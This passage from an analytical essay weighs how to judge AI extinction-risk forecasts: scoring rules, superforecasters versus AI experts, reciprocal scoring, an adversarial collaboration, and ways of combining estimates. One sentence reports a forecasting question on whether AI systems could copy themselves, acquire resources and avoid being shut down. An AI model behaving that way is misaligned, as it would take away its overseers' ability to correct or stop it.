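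They also write that no scoring rule adequately penalizes people who overestimate tiny risks. MacKay describes a proper rule that could make false alarms expensive for someone paid to forecast earthquakes. If the forecaster gives an earthquake probability *q*, they earn 1 − *q* each period and lose the absolute value of the logarithm of *q* if an earthquake happens. Saying one in ten instead of one in a million costs them nearly a tenth of their usual pay in every period without an earthquake. This rule gives people a reason to be careful with small probabilities, but it can't make up for having too few questions.

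### From rare events to extinction

Superforecasters earned their title in tournaments that asked a different kind of question. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organizers wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor obvious, so they used ones whose outcomes experts had judged to be between 10% and 90% likely. In a tournament of that kind, F and G would give the same answer to every question and get the same score.

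A group including Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, had called superforecasting a "masquerade." In their reply, Tetlock and his co-authors admit that nobody had tested whether their methods for selecting and training forecasters work on very unlikely events, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink toward zero as events get rarer. But they also point out that their critics can't avoid probabilities. Governments can't prepare fully for every disaster someone can imagine, so anyone who says which ones deserve attention is roughly estimating how likely they are.

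A test of skill on rare events would have to score them separately from other questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 toss-up questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the toss-ups gets an average Brier score of about 0.125 (lower is better). Someone who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the toss-ups gets about 0.1, and so looks like the better forecaster.

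Passing such a test might not make a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk from AI more believable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would start to expect aliens, because predicting elections is nothing like predicting a landing. In the thought experiment, G makes the same mistake with every small probability, but a real forecaster might be excellent at predicting bank failures and hopeless at predicting what AI will do.

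Much of the skill in forecasting bank failures or earthquakes lies in finding the right base rate. Extinction from AI doesn't have one, so a good record on such questions may reflect a skill that is of little use here. Unlikely events without an agreed base rate, including some that involve AI, would make a better test. Hundreds of questions are now easier to supply because language models can write and check them in bulk. But one unexpected advance could change the answers to many questions about AI, so 800 of them might contain much less information than 800 independent ones. Someone would also have to argue that judging these events is enough like judging extinction for the record to be relevant.

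Track records on other subjects could fairly easily help settle one part of the disagreement, because some of the gap seems to come from general pessimism or optimism rather than from views about AI. Someone who regularly gives a 3% chance to events that happen 0.3% of the time, across many subjects, is probably too high on AI as well, and someone with the opposite habit is probably too low. A test on rare events could measure this tendency directly and allow a correction for it, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether AI is a special case.

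### Rewarding people for predicting one another

The XPT's organizers tried to avoid the long wait for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. If the others are careful and honest, a forecaster can usually predict their answers best by making his or her own best guess about the truth.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the main difficulty with an example in which three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious work, they have to do it too to match the answer. Tournaments can encourage serious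 work by choosing forecasters with good records and keeping them from coordinating with the people they have to predict.

Reciprocal scoring did well in an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. One group could win money for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a measure that also used people's ranges, the second group did slightly worse than the first. So reciprocal scoring can get people to make an effort, but these were ordinary questions about the next few weeks, and participants had past data for each one.

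In August 2020, the same researchers had asked two teams of top forecasters to predict how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under different policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But even if the forecasters had predicted one another perfectly, their forecasts of deaths could still have been far off. The median forecast for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

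Reciprocal scoring can't correct an error that everyone shares, because the true answer plays no part in the score. In the paper's mathematical model, each forecaster gets a noisy but unbiased signal about the truth, so the errors cancel out on average. Suppose instead that every signal is too low by an amount *b*, and only one forecaster knows it. If this person cares about the truth with weight *α* and about matching the others with weight *π*, the best strategy is to raise their forecast by only

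*b* × *α* / (*α* + *π*).

When the prize for matching matters three times as much as the truth, the one person who knows about the error corrects a quarter of it, and corrects less as the prize grows.

The XPT avoided this pressure by asking people for their own probability separately from their predictions of others' answers. But a high score for those predictions then shows only that someone understands what other people think. Both groups had thought AI very unlikely to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did. Anyone who predicted their answers exactly would have earned an excellent reciprocal score on that question, whether or not they expected AI to win.

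Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock support reciprocal scoring but write that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth" and may come from shared misconceptions. They suggest treating reciprocal scores as a second-best measure and checking them against real outcomes wherever possible, which nobody can do for extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that reciprocal scoring works only if more effort brings people closer to the truth and there is no easier way to guess what others will say. They doubt that effort helps much on AI extinction, where there is so little evidence to find. The XPT's medians are also public now, which gives forecasters an easier way to guess. Forecasters in a future tournament may therefore converge on similar figures only because they have read the XPT's.

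## If novelty weakens both groups, what probability should one hold?

Novelty leaves superforecasters without good base rates and AI experts without practice, but one group could still be more accurate than the other. The fact that novelty weakens both is therefore not enough reason to hold a probability midway between theirs.

### An invented example

Suppose two advisers estimate the same quantity. Their errors are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low. An adviser's error variance is the average of his or her squared errors, so a bigger variance means a worse adviser. The most accurate way to combine the two estimates is to weight each one by 1 divided by its variance. All the variances here are made up:

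| Effect of novelty | Error variances | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 4 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| Adds 20 to both | 21 and 24 | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| Adds 20 to the first adviser and 5 to the second | 21 and 9 | 0.30 and 0.70 |

If novelty adds the same amount, *N*, to both advisers' variances, the first adviser's weight becomes (4 + *N*)/(5 + 2*N*), which approaches one half as *N* grows but never reaches it. If novelty hurts the better adviser more, the other can become the more accurate one. So even if we know that novelty weakens both groups, we can't tell which is better without knowing how much accuracy each loses, and nobody has measured that for extinction. The loss probably isn't equal at every step, since AI experts have done better than superforecasters at predicting what AI can do but have no such record on the later steps.

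The two groups may also share some mistakes, as when both underestimated AI progress. If novelty adds the same error, with a variance of 20, to both advisers' estimates, the best weights are still 0.80 and 0.20, because reweighting can't remove an error they share.

Suppose the reader in this example also has a starting estimate of their own, with a variance of 10. Without the error from novelty, that estimate should get 7% of the total weight. If novelty adds a separate error with a variance of 20 to each adviser's estimate, the reader's estimate should get 53%, or 68% if the advisers share the error. The less the advisers know, the more the answer depends on what the reader believed before asking them, which is a bigger problem because people disagree about where to start.

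### Eight weeks of argument

Skeptical and concerned forecasters disagreed in FRI's adversarial collaboration, held in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account. The eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

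For eight weeks the participants debated on a forum and in one-on-one video calls, in which they had to summarize each other's views. They and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas for events by 2030 that might change someone's mind. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

Some readers of the XPT had suspected that its two groups disagreed because they hadn't understood each other. This project makes that less likely, because by the end each side could list the other's main arguments fairly well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics left out the argument the concerned group had listed first, that survival requires many things to go right.

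The estimates barely moved. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that fall came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4.

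The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. In both, the median forecast was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The groups also disagreed when FRI asked a question that didn't depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places. The median probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32% among concerned participants and 1% among skeptics.

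News before 2030 probably won't settle the matter either. One of the most promising questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by then that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant, on average.

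### Which claim is extraordinary?

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

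One participant called these ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure." The choice of default can matter more than any individual probability. Suppose four independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being met. The probability of extinction is about 6% if extinction requires all four, but about 94% if survival requires all four. This is an extreme version of Lifland's objection to Carlsmith's six premises, and estimating each condition more carefully would not resolve it.

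Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. One wrote that skeptics can rely on the historical record, since no very deadly technology has ever been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain has ever run entirely without people. The concerned side's arguments have so many steps, this commenter said, because it has to explain why the future will be different. Another replied that a case isn't more likely to be true because it is harder to make, that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records. The second commenter also thought AI safety researchers were more likely to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

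Those are fair reasons to discount the concerned group's 20%, but they don't justify the skeptics' 0.12%. A court can use a burden of proof to decide a case when neither side has persuaded it, but a forecaster still has to give a number. The record of harmless inventions is too short to support one as low as 0.12%. With the formula for estimating a rate from zero events, reaching that figure would take about 416 inventions that seemed threatening but proved harmless, five times as many as Freitas-Groff's longest count.

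### Choosing between advisers

Philosophers have studied how a person should use other people's opinions. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, begins with complete deference. If you treat a weather forecaster as an expert, then on learning that she gives rain a 60% chance, you do too. In general,

P(*H* | the adviser gives *H* probability *x*) = *x*.

Nobody can defer completely to both XPT groups, because they would have to assign extinction both a 3% and a 0.38% chance. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right anyway, because a prediction as absurd as a rain of eggplants would make anyone stop trusting the forecaster.

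In his account of partial deference, Elga separates how far to trust an adviser from what to do with the adviser's opinion once that is settled. He doesn't try to answer the question of trust, which he calls huge, difficult and different for every field. The dispute between superforecasters and AI experts is mostly about trust, so Elga's theory can't settle it.

It can rule out some bad ways of choosing, though. Suppose you and a friend judge a series of horse races, and you start out thinking you are equally good at it. Whenever you disagree, you feel 70% sure that you are right. After enough disagreements, you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, without ever having checked a result. Elga calls this absurd and concludes that you should give equal weight to the opinion of anyone you consider equally likely to be right. Someone who already favors low estimates of AI risk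 can easily make the same mistake. They may take each high estimate as more evidence that AI experts exaggerate, although nobody has checked any of these extinction forecasts.

Elga explains why the equal weight view often doesn't require people who disagree to meet in the middle. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann doesn't consider Beth equally likely to be right about abortion. The skeptics and the concerned group in FRI's study seem to have regarded each other in much the same way. The skeptics would have changed their estimates most on learning whether superforecasters had become more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, one of the most informative questions was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates, but the answer wouldn't have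 changed the median skeptic's estimate at all.

For a reader with no firm views on the underlying issues, giving the two groups roughly equal weight is a sensible starting point. The groups may not be equally accurate, but this reader can't yet say which is better. Looking at the evidence might then move someone away from equal weights, as Clancy's three-in-four bet on the superforecasters shows for biological risk.

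### Judging the arguments directly

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) rejects the equal weight view. Kelly agrees that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, their owners should trust both readings equally. But people who disagree about an argument can also examine the argument. On Kelly's "total evidence view," they should consider both the original evidence and who believes what. Otherwise, two people who both misread the evidence could average their mistakes and feel justified.

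Kelly also doubts that a body of evidence always supports exactly one degree of confidence. If he is right, two people could reasonably give extinction different probabilities based on the same facts about AI, though it doesn't follow that any probability would be reasonable. The debate is still open. Justin (2025), in *More hope for conciliationism*, defends the view that people should move toward the opinions of equals who disagree with them, and notes that critics had already declared the view defeated.

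Judging the arguments directly lets a reader trust different people on different steps. For example, a reader might rely on AI experts for the chance that AGI arrives by 2070, but give both groups equal weight on what would happen afterward. The two groups' estimates of extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070, were 1% and 6%, which average to 3.5%. If the reader thinks AGI is 80% likely by 2070, the risk comes to 2.8%, ignoring any danger from AI if AGI comes later.

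The reader has had no more practice forecasting extinction than anyone else. The skeptics' 80 hours of work hardly changed their median estimate, and more facts might not have helped, because participants drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. FRI asked how their estimates would change if they learned that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants said they would raise their estimate of the risk, and eight said they would lower it. Some thought such growth would show that dangerous AI was close, and others thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI.

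### Averaging the two numbers

A reader who doesn't want to judge the arguments can average the XPT medians of 3% and 0.38%. The arithmetic mean is 1.69%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The two sets of odds are about 0.0309 and 0.0038, which gives

√(0.0309 × 0.0038) ≈ 0.0108,

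or a probability of about 1.07%.

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one group has the right number and that each group is equally likely to be right. Giving the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right would change the answer to 1.04%. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks that both groups are estimating the same risk and that each is as likely to be several times too high as several times too low.

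As with the candidate base rates, the choice of method matters more when the estimates are further apart. For the 20% and 0.12% at the end of the adversarial collaboration, the arithmetic mean is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. In one pair that Rosenberg and colleagues discuss, a concerned participant said 30% and a skeptic said 0.0000001%. The arithmetic mean is then 15%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 0.002%. A single forecast of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whereas the arithmetic mean of two forecasts is always at least half the higher one.

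In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging improves these forecasts, because most forecasters may share the same biases. They suspect that both groups tend to be too worried. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and many hobbyist forecasters are also interested in extinction risks. But a shared error could also make the estimates too low, since both groups underestimated what AI would achieve. Averaging saves a reader from picking a side without good reason, but the result is still a guess based on two estimates made before ChatGPT.

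### Holding a range

Someone may feel they know too little to justify any single number. Some philosophers allow imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's opinion as a set of numbers, such as everything from 0.38% to 3%.

Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. If a safety measure is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.1%, every number in the range justifies it. But if another measure is worthwhile only above 1%, some numbers in the range justify it and others don't. The person then needs an extra rule, such as acting on the highest number, which would mean taking the measure, or waiting until every number is above 1%, which would mean holding off. People can also disagree about where the range should end. The medians from the adversarial collaboration would widen it to 0.12–20%.

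Narayanan and Kapoor's essay notes a related problem. Scoring rules assume that a forecaster has one definite belief, although on a question like this most people's beliefs cover a wide range. The rules then reward the forecaster for reporting the mean of that range, which can be well above the middle. For example, suppose someone thinks the true risk is between 0.1% and 10%, and is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. If the belief is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median is 1%, but the mean is

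(10% − 0.1%) / ln 100 ≈ 2.1%.

If the range instead runs from 0.01% to 100%, the median is still 1%, but the mean rises to about 11%. So a person who becomes less sure may need to give a higher probability, even if their best guess at the true risk stays the same. The increase comes almost entirely from the top of the range, so someone with good reasons to rule out very high risks should expect a much smaller increase.

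### Keeping the numbers out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers forecasting extinction risk, but they don't want governments to rely on the forecasts. Part of their argument is about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom has to give reasons, especially if the limits will hurt some people much more than others, whereas someone who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't, because others can ignore the odds. For example, if a government restricted the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and change, the companies and users who lost out could fairly ask for a better reason than a forecaster's guess. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and they deliberately leave out the ways forecasts might be too low.

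Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about officials using these numbers in cost-benefit calculations. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development. Officials may also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across many levels of risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

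Defenders of forecasting can answer that governments make estimates even when they don't write them down. One official may call a risk of one in a million "negligible" and another may use the same word for 1%, and without numbers they might never notice that they disagree. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also a forecast. A reader of the essay argued similarly that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. This reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is low, but thought they should also help if it is high.

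The reader's objection seems right. Policies that suit any extinction risk between one in a million and one in a thousand may be far too weak if the risk is 5%, so even Narayanan and Kapoor's approach requires a rough view of which probabilities are plausible.

A single probability is still a poor guide to policy because, as another reader of the essay argued, officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, so the chance of extinction might be low. It would be a terrible mistake to cancel the mission because the chance was low. Similarly, a forecaster might give AI extinction a 1% chance only because they expect governments to act.

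Harford gives a business example in which even an accurate forecast would have been little help. A large mainframe maker carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

### What "nobody knows" implies

Nobody knows the risk, but that doesn't mean it is about 50%, as some people conclude, or that we can ignore it until someone proves it is real, as others do.

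The case for 50% depends on counting two equally likely possibilities, extinction and survival. If we split extinction by cause, into AI and something else, the same reasoning gives AI a one-third chance. Someone who knows nothing about the risk by 2050 or by 2100 would also have to give extinction a 50% chance by each date, which absurdly leaves no chance of extinction between them.

Justifying a negligible probability requires even more knowledge. Someone who gives just a 10% chance that the AI experts' 3% is correct can't reasonably put the risk below 0.3%.

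People also aren't completely ignorant. Freitas-Groff's possible base rates range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which leaves room for much disagreement, but one in a million and 50% are both outside that range.
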